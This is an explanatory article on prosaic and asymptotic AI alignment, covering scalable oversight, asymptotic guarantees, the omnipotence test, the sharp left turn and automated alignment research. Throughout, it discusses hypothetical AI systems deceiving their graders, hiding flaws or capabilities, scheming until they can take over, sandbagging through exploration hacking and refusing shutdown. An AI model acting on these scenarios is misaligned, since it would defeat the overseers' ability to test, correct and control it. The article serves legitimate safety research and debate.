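# Asymptotic and prosaic alignment: guarantees in the limit of capability, and what work on current AI systems can contribute to them

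## What the two terms mean

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Prosaic alignment means aligning advanced AI on the assumption that developers build it with known machine-learning techniques, without new ideas about how intelligence works. A system, or a method for making systems, is asymptotically aligned if it stays safe as capability grows without bound. A method can be prosaic, asymptotic, both or neither, because the first term describes how the AI is built and the second describes how far its safety extends. People in the field still often use the words as near-opposites, with "prosaic" for modest work on today's chatbots and "asymptotic" for more ambitious work.

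### Reward, oversight and distribution shift

Alignment is commonly defined as the problem of ensuring that AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions or values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) starts from this definition but disputes that these intentions or values add up to one fixed target. It also argues that even with a fixed target and an unchanging environment, there may be no general guarantee that a complex system will meet the target across all relevant conditions. Most of the work on limits sets aside the question of whether a fixed target exists. It assumes a specification, such as "answers questions correctly", and asks whether a system can meet it.

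Modern AI systems learn their behaviour largely through training by reward. The system produces an output, the output is scored, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the neural network so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. With a language model, the score often comes from people who compare answers, or from a second network that predicts which answers those people would prefer. The score can be wrong, because a grader who cannot check an answer will reward one that looks right. A network that aims to do the task and one that aims to please the grader can also earn the same rewards for a long time, so a high score is not enough to tell them apart.

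Grading AI systems' work gets harder as the systems become more capable. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let a weaker judge correctly reward or check the work of a stronger AI. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of large language models, treats it as a core technical challenge of "superalignment", the problem of making superintelligent systems act according to human values. One proposal is debate, a training game in which AI systems argue before a weaker judge under rules designed so that honest answers win.

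Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained or tested on and those it later meets. A model may pass every test as an assistant for programmers and then be used to run a company's servers. Growth in capability also causes a shift, because a stronger system has options that its predecessor lacked and may be able to tell a test from real use. Ordinary machine-learning evidence is therefore a poor guide to safety. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do, usually on average, with alignment research, which has to supply evidence that hazardous behaviour is absent in the worst case and under conditions that the evaluation did not contain.

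### Christiano's prosaic AI

Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, popularised the word "prosaic" in an essay of November 2016. He imagined an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could replicate human behaviour but involved no qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Developers would build it by adding computation and data to the kind of learning algorithms they already had. He gave this a reasonable chance, "more than 10%", though he did not call it likely, and he thought that nobody would know how to align the result.

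Christiano's example was an automated company trained by reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to maximise profit. If the learning is powerful enough, the company beats human organisations at making and selling widgets, and also at influencing government policy, extortion and manipulation. Its shareholders benefit for as long as they keep effective control of the hardware and the reward signal. Christiano saw no ready way to make such a system represent their interests once it became too powerful for them and the police to control. Restraining powerful systems would help only while everyone did it, since anyone who restrained theirs less would gain an economic advantage.

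Christiano gave three reasons for working on this case. The work can start now. Alignment proposals depend only weakly on the details that the builders of a prosaic AGI would learn along the way, such as the network's architecture or the tricks that stabilise training. He also put an upper bound on the value of waiting. Even if each possible design needs a completely different approach, a researcher can bet on the most likely design, so knowing the answer in advance speeds up the work by at most a factor of 1/p, where p is the probability of that design. If p = 1/4, the factor is four. The bound assumes that someone can already list the possible designs, which is close to the prosaic assumption itself.

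The work also matters because a prosaic AGI that arrived before anyone understood alignment would be bad. Christiano expected that other kinds of AGI would use many of the same techniques and share some of the same problems. He also argued that alignment research matters more if powerful AI comes soon, in which case the AI is more likely to be prosaic.

Finally, nobody had shown that the problem was infeasible, though some researchers believed it was, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked on the theory of safe AI for years. They thought that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that "nobody can solve this" is a claim about every possible solution, and that the arguments for it were far less rigorous than such a claim requires. If the pessimists were right, he thought, proving it would be valuable,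 because the world would then have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe. This is a good reply to confident pessimism, but it gives little reason to expect success, since a problem can remain unsolved despite every attempt without anyone proving it impossible.

### Methods that keep working

That definition doesn't limit prosaic alignment to weak systems, and Christiano's essay *Scalable AI control* shows how far beyond them he wanted it to extend. The essay appears on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, whose index page he last edited on 2 February 2016, so it very probably predates the essay on prosaic AI by nine months or more. At the time, he used "AI control" to mean getting AI systems to do what people want to the best of the systems' abilities. He measured failure at it as the gap between how well AI can serve human values and how well it can serve other values.

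In the essay, Christiano called a method scalable if it continues to work, and preferably works better, as AI systems become more capable. He ruled out techniques that will eventually break and those that need continuous innovation to keep pace with capabilities. A method would still count if it made each new system 1% harder to deploy, but not if it relied on people discovering unknown insights later.

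For reinforcement learning, Christiano had a way to check whether a method relies on the system's limits. Researchers can easily imagine systems that are better and better at optimising whatever objective the feedback defines, up to one that literally picks the output with the highest reward. They can then consider whether the method would still work with that system. Christiano credited MIRI with this habit of thought. MIRI's circle has a harsher version, the omnipotence test, which a design passes only if it would stay safe even if the system could do anything at all. Christiano's version assumes that reinforcement learning stays dominant, which he thought plausible though unlikely, and that nobody gets better at designing rewards, which he thought implausible. He offered it as a way to find research problems rather than as a forecast.

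Two of Christiano's examples fail in different ways. In one, the user presses a button to reward the system for each task done well. This would be fine with weak systems, but a system that truly maximises its reward would do better to deceive or threaten the person with the button, and to protect its own hardware so that the rewards keep coming. In the other, a car learns to copy a human driver. As the learning algorithm improves, the car converges on human driving, including the few hundred milliseconds a person takes to react to brake lights, and does not become dangerous. He still counted it as unscalable because it falls behind systems that optimise directly for good driving.

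Christiano therefore used "scalable" to mean more than staying safe. *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017), a set of slides that reuses the essay's title, set out the combined goal two months after the essay on prosaic AI. The goal is to build an aligned counterpart to whatever AI actually works, nearly as efficient as the original, using a method that keeps working as the ingredients improve. If no such counterpart exists, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment. The car that imitates its driver could satisfy a pure safety requirement in the limit and still miss this goal.

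### A local claim and three limits

The word "asymptotic" comes from mathematics, where it describes what happens as some quantity goes to infinity. In alignment, people have let at least three different quantities go to infinity, and the resulting claims are easy to confuse until someone writes them out. The natural starting point is the claim that testing can support. Local alignment is good behaviour at the capability levels and in the situations actually tested:

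The **local claim** is that, for every system s that the method produces with capability at most c, Pr[s fails on x] ≤ ε, where x is drawn from D.

D is a distribution of situations, such as the mix of requests that a model's users send. The ceiling c is the highest capability anyone has tested, and the error tolerance ε is the small fraction of cases in which the claim allows failure. All three are fixed in advance. For a single system, a tester who draws about 3/ε cases at random from D and sees no failures can be 95% confident that the system's failure rate on D is below ε, so a tolerance of one in ten thousand takes some 30,000 trials without a failure. This confidence applies only to cases drawn from D, so it does not cover inputs picked by an opponent. *Beyond the Black Box* reports 2024 theoretical work by Wolf and colleagues which implies that methods that weaken a bad behaviour without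 removing it cannot guarantee safety against such an opponent.

#### Resources in one training process

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published the research agenda of its alignment team in May 2025. The team aims at what it calls asymptotic guarantees. An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that a process meets a stated specification if it is given enough resources, such as data, training time and network capacity. In the form usual in learning theory:

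**Resource limit.** For every ε > 0, there is a resource level R₀ such that Pr[M_R fails on x] ≤ ε for every R ≥ R₀. Here, M_R is the model that the process yields with resources R, and x is drawn from D.

The statement no longer includes the ceiling c, and the tolerance can be made as small as desired with enough resources. The statement still includes D, and it gives no value for R₀, which could be far larger than the resources anyone has in practice.

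The team chose this kind of claim as a compromise because it judged that experiments on current models may be too weak to establish sufficient safety, and that formal verification of a whole system may be too hard. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting, and the team wrote that it was far from being able to build one on such guarantees. A proof about the outcome of training needs separate evidence that real training reaches that outcome. Training could fail to reach it because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain behaviour during training so that the behaviour cannot be reinforced.

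UK AISI also points out that standard learning theory treats the failures ε allows as randomly scattered over D, but a sufficiently advanced model might choose where they occur. If it answers only one question in ten thousand falsely, and those are the questions about whether its own code is safe to run, it satisfies the bound and can still cause the harm it intends.

#### Capability of the finished system

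Christiano's scalable methods concern a different quantity, the strength of the system that comes out:

A guarantee in the limit of capability means that there is a single method A such that, for every capability level c, A(c) fails with probability at most ε on an input drawn from the distribution D_c.

A(c) is the system that method A builds from AI ingredients of capability c, and D_c is the range of situations that a system of that strength meets. Swapping the order of the claim's opening words, to "for every capability level c there is a method A", would make it much weaker, because it would permit a new technique at each level, as long as somebody finds each one in time. Christiano did not want to depend on such continuous innovation.

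A constant ε is probably not good enough here. A system that makes a million consequential decisions a year and errs in one of ten thousand makes a hundred errors a year. At a billion decisions it makes a hundred thousand, and a stronger system can do more harm with each. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models humans and AI in conflict and bargaining, and reaches the related conclusion that the required degree of alignment approaches perfection as the AI's capability increases. The result assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that the value it gets from one more unit of resources grows without bound relative to the value humans get from it. Anyone who thinks an AI's demand for resources can level off can reject the conclusion. The model also supports a shrinking ε only by analogy, because a degree of alignment is not a failure rate. If the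 tolerance must shrink, the statement needs to replace ε with an ε(c) that goes to zero as capability c increases.

Researchers disagree about whether "for every capability level" describes anything definite. Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026), in a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, describe a continuum of machine intelligence. Its endpoint, which they call Universal AI, is a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that they consider theoretically well understood. Christiano had denied in *Scalable AI control* that AI progresses along any unified spectrum of capability, and he concluded that a method can only scale with respect to a particular kind of progress, such as faster computers, better optimisation or richer classes of model. An ideal endpoint does not resolve his objection, because systems could approach it by many routes, and a method might work on one route and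 fail on another.

#### Number of successors

A successor is a later AI system that an earlier one helped to design, train or evaluate. The first system in such a line is s₀, the next is s₁, and so on.

**Successor limit.** There is a small δ such that, for every n: Pr[s₀, s₁, …, sₙ are all safe] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here a single δ has to cover the whole line of systems, however long it gets. A fixed risk per generation, even a tiny one, would not satisfy this if each generation faces the risk anew. The risks have to fall fast enough that their total stays small. Unlike the other statements, the successor limit also concerns how well each system trains the next. A model could behave perfectly towards its users and still make an honest mistake in training its replacement. The line can also go wrong without any growth in capability, if each retrained model departs a little from the last.

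How long an alignment guarantee must hold depends on what people do with it. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, Joe Carlsmith discusses plans that avoid the problem, rather than solve it, because nobody builds superintelligent agents. He observes that such a plan fails unless it prevents those agents from ever being built or eventually becomes a way of handling them. A guarantee about only the next two models does not establish which of these outcomes will follow.

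A guarantee in one of these limits does not imply a guarantee in the others. A proof that a training game yields correct answers on D, given enough resources, does not show what the resulting system does in situations that only a stronger system meets. A method that worked at every capability level would still need someone to keep applying it, and if that someone is an AI, the successor limit applies again. Usage reflects this. Some researchers reserve "asymptotic alignment" for techniques that would align arbitrarily intelligent systems, while others would extend it to a series of local techniques if there is good reason to expect the series to end in a lasting safe state.

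### Two separate axes

"Prosaic" and "asymptotic" are independent properties of a method. To show this, the table sorts methods according to the kind of AI they are for and how far the safety they aim for extends.

| | Meant to hold in a limit | Holds only locally |
|---|---|---|
| **AI built with known machine learning** | Debate, backed by an asymptotic guarantee, as UK AISI proposes | A reward button in the user's hand |
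| **AI built on new ideas about intelligence** | MIRI's programme of designing AI from principles | A sealed test environment for early versions of a new kind of AI |

Debate is prosaic because it trains ordinary neural networks by reward, and asymptotic because the hoped-for theorem concerns the limit of increasing resources. The reward button is also prosaic, but by Christiano's account it stops being adequate as systems improve. MIRI's researchers wanted safety that would survive extreme capability, and they did not expect to get it from networks found by gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's numbers. They preferred designs derived from something like probability theory. The example in the last cell, which is neither prosaic nor asymptotic, is invented. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that future AI will differ in type from present AI and will be egregiously misaligned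 without a conceptual breakthrough. Someone who accepted this forecast might build a sealed environment for the first, weak versions of such an AI, which would hold until a later version could get out.

The left-hand column lists aims. Nobody has a working method for either of its cells.

### How "prosaic" came to mean "chatbot"

The meaning of "prosaic" has changed since 2016. AISafety.info's introductory entry *What is prosaic alignment?* still gives the original definition, and infers from it that because prosaic researchers assume existing techniques suffice for AGI, their work is "often relatively concrete and empirical" and they test proposals on existing systems. This accurately describes much of the work, but readers could easily conclude that the goal is to align those existing systems rather than AGI.

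Some readers had made that mistake by the time of *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of an early September 2021 conversation with MIRI's co-founder. One reader commented there that if superintelligence never happens, prosaic alignment is the only kind there is. Another objected that "prosaic" was "never meant to imply 'dumb'", since Christiano's research was all about aligning superintelligence and he expected current techniques to scale to very high capability. More recent forum comments still use "prosaic alignment" for designing chatbot personas, making models follow their users' intent and keeping them under control, and contrast it with an "ambitious alignment" that would match human values precisely.

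The contrast between local and asymptotic came from an attempt to name this gap better. In 2026 plex, a user of LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of alignment takes place, published a post called *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*. plex argued that progress on making the chatbot Claude friendly differs from progress on making it safe to build a superintelligence, and that the field was giving itself false comfort by using one word for both. A commenter suggested the wording "Local alignment != asymptotic alignment", saying that the original title made the claim without giving a mechanism. plex then added a note at the top of the post that credits the wording to the gears to ascension, another user, and describes it as crisper and more cooperative than the post's own, though less catchy.

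The reply defined alignment as local if its bounds, "empirical or formal", are tight enough for the good behaviour to generalise within a known regime. Alignment is asymptotic if there is some form of confidence that uncertainty about the system's alignment decreases as the model does more work. A mathematical proof can therefore be local if it covers only a bounded set of conditions, and an experiment could in principle support a claim of asymptotic alignment.

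Another participant in the discussion of *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* would have preferred "local versus global", with "global" meaning that the bounds hold over the entire range of deployment. The proposer of "asymptotic" replied that a model with no bad behaviour on any input would be a big success, but wanted the term to describe the limit of unbounded iteration in development, and with it consequences of the model's actions arbitrarily far into the future. This is the successor limit described above, whereas UK AISI had used "asymptotic" a year earlier for resources within one training process. The proposer also thought that asymptotic alignment does not require a certified proof. It would be surprising, though, to have it on empirical grounds without the model predicting that it or a successor would one day be able to supply such a proof. Any model could make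 that prediction, so people would need a way to check whether it was justified.

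## The view that safety must hold in the limit

One group of writers thinks local alignment is hardly evidence about superintelligence. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's thesis that if any group builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, everyone on Earth will die. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, by plex, makes the more limited claim that well-behaved products could help, but that somebody must still solve the problem of superintelligence at some stage of any plan.

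MIRI researchers called for this kind of safety in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). They wanted solutions that would still apply to systems far more capable than those of the day, and considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on the system never discovering some fact or thinking of some strategy. In one of their examples, a program learns a video game by maximising its score. If it becomes capable enough to find a glitch that yields points, it stops playing the game as its designers intended, so the added capability makes it worse at the intended task. A system that understands its programmers also has an incentive to hide any flaw in its objective, because they would fix the flaw if they knew about it. The agenda concerned systems built with algorithms much like those of modern machine learning, so the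 alignment it called for was both prosaic and asymptotic.

### The omnipotence test

*Omnipotence test for AI safety* (Yudkowsky, 2016) explains the reasoning behind MIRI's harshest check on a design. Yudkowsky argues that if an AI would cause a disaster once it knew every fact and could bring about any outcome, its programmers have written something that in some sense wants to hurt them and lacks only the knowledge or power to do it, and he asks why they don't write different code. A design also passes the test if the system fails safely, for instance by pausing to ask a user.

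Yudkowsky defends the test because people cannot put reliable upper bounds on what an advanced system will work out or be able to do, so its safety should not depend on their guesses. The test doesn't assume that anyone will build an omnipotent AI. He gives the example of a rocket whose engines would explode if four planets lined up. Even if the next line-up were a century away, NASA's engineers would conclude that the code mishandles some general case, and fix it.

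This view changes how one would build a pause button. Programmers who plan to press pause when they see an unexpected gain in power are assuming that the gain will be slow enough for them to react. Yudkowsky would have the AI detect any new, unvetted capability and suspend itself until someone has vetted it. Similarly, limiting an AI to approved kinds of plan is safer than giving it a list of forbidden plans, because the list may not cover new options that open up. Yudkowsky also counts it as a bug if the AI searches for a way round a security measure, even if the search is bound to fail. He still wants physical precautions, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals, but as a second line of defence.

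The test takes one design and removes the limits on its knowledge and options. A guarantee in the limit of capability covers a whole series of systems, so passing the test does not provide one. A system that suspended itself at every gain in ability could pass and still be of little use, much like Christiano's car that copies its driver.

plex sets a similarly severe standard for what people can do with a model. In the original sense of the word, plex argues, a model is not aligned if someone can use it to write code that jailbreaks other models, meaning code that gets them to ignore their safety training, and so enables dangerous research. A commenter called this a strawman. Suppose a well-meaning model sits in a sealed environment, and a safety researcher asks it for a jailbreak in order to study defences. A refusal blocks useful work, and compliance fails plex's standard. plex agreed that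 the standard may look unreasonable today, but thought it necessary once strong superintelligence exists, because a world that is to last indefinitely cannot contain a system that somebody could turn against all of it.

Another participant replied that governments could do this job through surveillance, as they do with nuclear weapons, so the model's own guardrails need not. How aligned a model has to be would then depend on the society around it. If everyone could download a superintelligence and nobody regulated AI, the model would have to resist retraining for dangerous purposes, which the participant thought was probably infeasible. This is a good reason not to apply the omnipotence test to every deployed system. But relying on governments requires institutions that last as long as the danger does, and Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect catastrophe, argues that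 they won't. It estimates that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to, and says that restraint by the big actors only delays this unless progress in hardware and software halts everywhere. Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on institutions, since they want the world to back off from superintelligence entirely, but stopping such projects is a simpler task than judging which are safe.

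### A test subject with its own aims

*Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* objects to using ordinary experiments on superhuman systems. Scientists usually assume that they can repeat an experiment without ending the world, that nobody inside it is faking the data, and that the data were not designed to persuade them. Laid out step by step, the argument about faked data runs:

1. Good behaviour in a test is evidence of good aims only if the system is not behaving well in order to mislead the tester.
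2. A system that understands its situation, and has aims its developers would remove, gains by looking aligned.
3. A sufficiently capable system can do this without the developers noticing.
4. Therefore, above some level of capability, passing tests does not show that a system is aligned.

*AGI Ruin* adds that the system could hide how capable it is, so the developers might not know that it had reached that level.

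The third premise is the weakest. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, disputed it in the discussion of his post *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. He finds it highly unlikely that AI systems would hide their intentions perfectly for years while remaining imperfect at everything else. For that to happen, one generation of models would have to care only about taking over, identify with later generations, and conceal its aim while waiting for them to act. He expects any tendency to act covertly to change gradually between generations, so people would observe it well before superintelligence.

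A commenter replied with an argument about two capability thresholds. Suppose AIs can reliably hide bad aims above capability X and can take over only above a much higher capability Y. Researchers can study schemers only below X, but their methods have to work up to Y. Schemers just below X are already hard to catch, and if training stops the visible scheming, researchers cannot tell whether it removed the bad aims or taught the model to hide them. The commenter considered this case relatively pessimistic but not implausible. Another participant, who had co-written a paper on scheming with Barak, expected the rate of observed misbehaviour to fall to zero by default, and expected this to look like progress.

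Barak accepted that scheming is among the hardest things to study but still expected useful results. Whether he is right depends largely on whether X is below Y, and by how much. The pessimists have some support, because fooling one company's tests looks easier than defeating humanity. But deceiving people in every one of millions of conversations is much harder than deceiving them once, which favours Barak.

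### Before and after

The central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book does not need an AI that deceives anyone during testing. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it the fundamental difficulty that AI researchers face:

1. Before some point, AI cannot defeat humanity. After it, AI can, and knows that it can.
2. This difference in options may change what an AI does.
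3. Developers can learn from failed tests only before that point, because afterwards a failure kills them.
4. Therefore, their alignment methods must work on the first attempt in conditions where nobody has been able to test them.

The supplement compares this with making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of a country after a trial as mock dictator of a town. The trial reveals little about how Bob would use real power, because the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job. As a real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament, an option he didn't have when he could only abuse pretend power in front of an audience.

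Developers could try to convince a weaker AI that it has a way to seize control, then train it not to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to be fooled differs from one that has built a real weapon and understands it in detail. Researchers could also try to read the AI's internal states and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. That prediction would depend on a theory of how minds change as they grow more capable, which nobody could have tested on an AI that could really seize control. *AGI Ruin* also questions whether researchers could provoke every dangerous problem early, since they would first have to foresee all of them and then produce each in a form whose solution carries over to more capable AI.

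The supplement uses a thought experiment to show how strong evidence can mislead. Aliens offer Earth great wealth for one interstellar delivery and threaten to destroy it if the delivery fails. Scientists who had just discovered Newton's mechanics would have an enormous record of correct predictions, but they would fail because the theory breaks down near the speed of light. Their main warning would have been a few small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

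The example depends on having only one launch. Newton's formula for the energy of a moving body is less than 1% too low at a tenth of the speed of light, and about 19% too low at half the speed of light. A space agency that could send a series of faster and faster probes would see the error grow. The critics dispute whether AI developers are in the position of that agency or of the aliens' customers.

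Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) accepts that alignment has to be right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that people can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then. It says Yudkowsky often blurs the two claims. A participant in the discussion of Barak's post made the related point that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A change of conditions is a reason to expect failure only if the conditions differ in some way that matters. Yudkowsky and Soares name one such difference, that the AI now has a real option to take over, but this matters only if the AI has some inclination to use it.

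Barak replaces the single Bob with a series of Bobs, who would work first as an intern, then as a junior employee, then as a manager. One might be the real mayor of a town long before any of them ran a country. Barak expects failures to grow larger along the way, and he thinks that if humanity ends badly, it will have had many chances to avoid that and missed them all.

However, an AI's power can grow gradually without giving developers gradual warning. One participant imagined an AI whose estimate of its own chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which acts only when the estimate reaches a threshold, such as 23%. Developers see nothing wrong through day 22, and on day 23 it makes an all-out attempt. A cautious company might trick the AI into an estimate that is five points too high, so that it acts on day 18. The company would probably contain it and could then study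 a real attempt, but would have run an 18% risk of a successful takeover. Barak objected that this treats all AI as a single agent that cares only about escaping. If many copies from several companies each made the same calculation, some would attempt a takeover and be caught.

Even with small steps, the tolerance for error in a model's goals must also shrink as its capability grows. A commenter in the same discussion imagined alignment methods that carry over perfectly, so that a weak model and a far stronger one have goals equally close to humanity's. The weak model does vaguely helpful things, while the strong one might get rid of humans to remake the world to suit its slightly different goals.

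### Whether capability generalises further than alignment

Yudkowsky and Soares have a further reason to expect the first critical try to fail. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicts that at some point an AI will begin to work well far outside its training, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that its alignment will not keep up. He calls this the "sharp left turn". The reasoning, which *AGI Ruin* shares, is roughly as follows:

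1. When an AI holds a false belief or reasons badly, its predictions and plans fail, and training can correct the fault.
2. The world does not correct a wrong goal in the same way. Developers have to supply the feedback through a proxy, such as human ratings, which a capable AI can also satisfy by deceiving or replacing the raters.
3. Many different goals fit the same training record, and skilled reasoning serves nearly all of them.
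4. Therefore, an AI's capabilities will extend to new situations further than its alignment does.

Soares describes capability as a well that many kinds of training slide into, because accurate thinking has the same structure everywhere. He argues that a system's goals can vary freely, and that nothing comparably strong pulls them towards what the developers want. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection optimised our ancestors for passing on their genes, and they evolved hunger and sexual desire because these served that end. Once humans could reason about reproduction, they invented condoms rather than adopting reproduction as their goal.

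Soares invents a developer called OpenMind to show how this might look from inside a company. OpenMind trains its systems to follow objectives stated in English, to let operators remove them from games, and to give correct answers to moral dilemmas. All of this works, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system suddenly becomes much more capable. It still reasons accurately, but it is no longer willing to be shut down, because a system that pursues almost any goal does better by staying on. Capabilities can jump this way without an AI rewriting itself, just as humans became far more capable than chimpanzees without being able to redesign their own brains.

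*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, compares these claims with two opposing essays, Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) and a 2024 piece in which Beren Millidge argues that alignment probably generalises further than capability. Optimists argue that an AI with a robust motive to be obedient or helpful can apply that motive in many situations, including new ones. Pessimists question whether the AI really has that motive in the first place. The review attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI, and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion.

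Christiano considers natural selection a weak analogy for AI training because developers can shape training deliberately, and he prefers the analogy of animal breeding. He thinks that if the smartest of the currently friendly humans carefully bred people for friendliness, that friendliness would plausibly hold until far beyond current human abilities. But a breeder would start with people who are already friendly, and nobody has an aligned superhuman AI to start from.

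Capabilities and alignment do differ in the feedback they get, but less sharply than the argument needs. Users notice when a coding model deletes their files, so some alignment failures get corrected. Some capabilities, such as judging plans that take decades to play out, get almost no feedback. Feedback on alignment is worst where the system can fool its judge, so the argument is strongest for systems that nobody can study yet. The evolutionary evidence is also a single case, as Soares acknowledges when he calls it the one real example of intelligence being developed.

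### Who has to prove what

The commenter who called plex's standard a strawman also saw no evidence that current alignment methods would fail to transfer to more capable models. If a company trains a model to follow a written constitution, and that model helps build the next, the commenter saw no reason why each successor shouldn't hold the same convictions more deeply. Someone replied sarcastically by asking for evidence that the methods would succeed, then explained that society should make companies prove safety first, rather than let them proceed until somebody proves harm. A third participant agreed, but observed that in nearly every field companies proceed until accidents happen. Medicine is an exception, since regulators require evidence that a drug is safe before it can be sold.

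A commenter on *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* likewise rejected the idea that those who warn of extinction have to prove the risk. Lawfare, by contrast, judges in a review of the book that its central thesis "remains unproven" and lists three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The company Mechanize wrote an essay answering critics who say its work will destroy the world, and *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reproduces it with comments.

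Soares had anticipated the charge of unfalsifiability. He said he would not count it as good news if a language model learned to answer moral questions as well as other questions. He wrote that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that AI passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn might too, though he could not specify the thresholds. He admitted that people who are sceptical now are liable to remain so until it is too late, because most of the advance evidence he expects has already arrived. Yudkowsky had voiced a similar worry in an exchange with Christiano on Arbital, a site for writing about alignment, where he was nervous about whether anyone could test their disagreement before the mission-critical stage.

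Barak asked what evidence from current AI would shift the pessimists' expectations. One participant said near-zero failure on today's safety tests would, with no deleted codebases and no lies in the model's written reasoning. So would a full explanation of how GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model by current standards, works inside. Either result would probably leave this person's overall view unchanged. Another participant warned that researchers who drive failure rates towards zero may mistake lower rates for progress.

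Lawfare's verdict is compatible with the demand that developers prove safety, because a thesis can be unproven and still likely enough to justify making developers answer it before they proceed. The burden of proof determines who has to stop while the evidence is unclear, not how strong the arguments for catastrophe are. Anyone who thinks a failure would be irreversible has good reason to put that burden on developers.

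### What would count as success

*AGI Ruin* denies at length that these arguments call for mathematical certainty, though people who hear them often assume they do. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI that carries out some huge, world-protecting engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in doing any better than near-certain extinction. Soares accepts the same bar and calls attempts at provable safety guarantees about AGI "silly". Neither thinks alignment is impossible. Yudkowsky writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future that listed the simple ideas which actually work.

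This standard looks far more lenient than the omnipotence test or the 2016 agenda, which referred to guarantees that a system makes "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period. The standards are consistent if the strict ones are rules for designing a system and the lenient one is for judging the outcome. Similarly, an engineer may design a bridge to carry ten times the expected load but be satisfied if it stays up.

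Yudkowsky also asks for something weaker than safety at every level of capability. In *AGI Ruin*, he wants one AI to perform one "pivotal act", a task large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. That requires alignment at a single level of capability, though one far above anything people can safely test. plex asks for guarantees in the successor limit, where safety must survive each time a model builds a more capable one.

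Such confidence need not rest on a finished formal proof. One participant in the discussion under plex's post thought experiments might one day demonstrate a training method that keeps alignment ahead of capability, but researchers do not yet know how to get such evidence reliably, and the evidence they do have is worrying.

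## The view that current methods can be carried upward step by step

Many researchers at the AI laboratories hope to align an AI that is about as good at alignment research as they are, and then have it help align the next one. They don't expect people to work out how to align a superintelligence without such help. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike accepts that aligning a superintelligence directly might be extremely difficult. He wants a model that does alignment research as well as people do, and that people trust to do it more than they trust themselves.

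Leike and Ilya Sutskever proposed an automated alignment researcher in 2023, when both worked at OpenAI. Leike is now at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that frontier models already contribute to the development of their successors, and raises the question of whether they could also help to align themselves. In a later summary of its research, Anthropic writes that once Claude is better than the best people at alignment research, the company "might want Claude to directly align its stronger successors".

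### The plan and its assumptions

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, set out the plan in order to criticise it. They work at UK AISI, and they describe AI development as a series of agents, each more capable than the one before. With the assumptions written in, the plan runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers build an AI about as capable at research as its overseers, and train it to behave well. This assumes that present methods still work at that level.
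2. They check that it isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly pursuing a hidden objective. This assumes that people understand most of what it does and that it can't fool their tests.
3. Many copies of it work with human researchers on how to align and test a somewhat stronger successor. This assumes that the problem is within their abilities, and that somebody can tell good research from bad.
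4. If the evidence shows that the risk is low, the developers deploy the successor and put it to work on the agent after that. This assumes that each gap in capability is small and that safety research keeps pace.

The plan works like a proof by induction, with experiments in place of proofs. It needs a trustworthy agent to start from and a reliable way of getting from each agent to the next. Nobody needs to start with a method that works at every level of capability. Unlike the methods that Christiano called scalable, this plan may need new ideas for each generation, but the researchers responsible for finding them improve as the problem gets harder. If safety requires a theorem about the limit, later agents could help to prove it. The risks of the individual steps could still add up over many successors.

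Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues for starting this way. He borrows Leike's term "alignment MVP", from the software term "minimum viable product", for an AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. An aligned superintelligence would meet that description, so an alignment MVP can't be harder to build than one. If people could align a superintelligence by themselves, they could build an alignment MVP and get its help with the rest. The plan might also work where people alone would fail.

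This argument shows that the intermediate goal is no harder than the final one, but the plan depends on it being much easier. Carlsmith thinks it is, but acknowledges that others could disagree. They might argue that aligning an AI that can do first-rate research is already nearly as hard as aligning a superintelligence. He also doesn't assume that people step aside once they have an alignment MVP. They could let the research proceed at full speed and intervene only when they see a problem.

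### Why Leike became more optimistic

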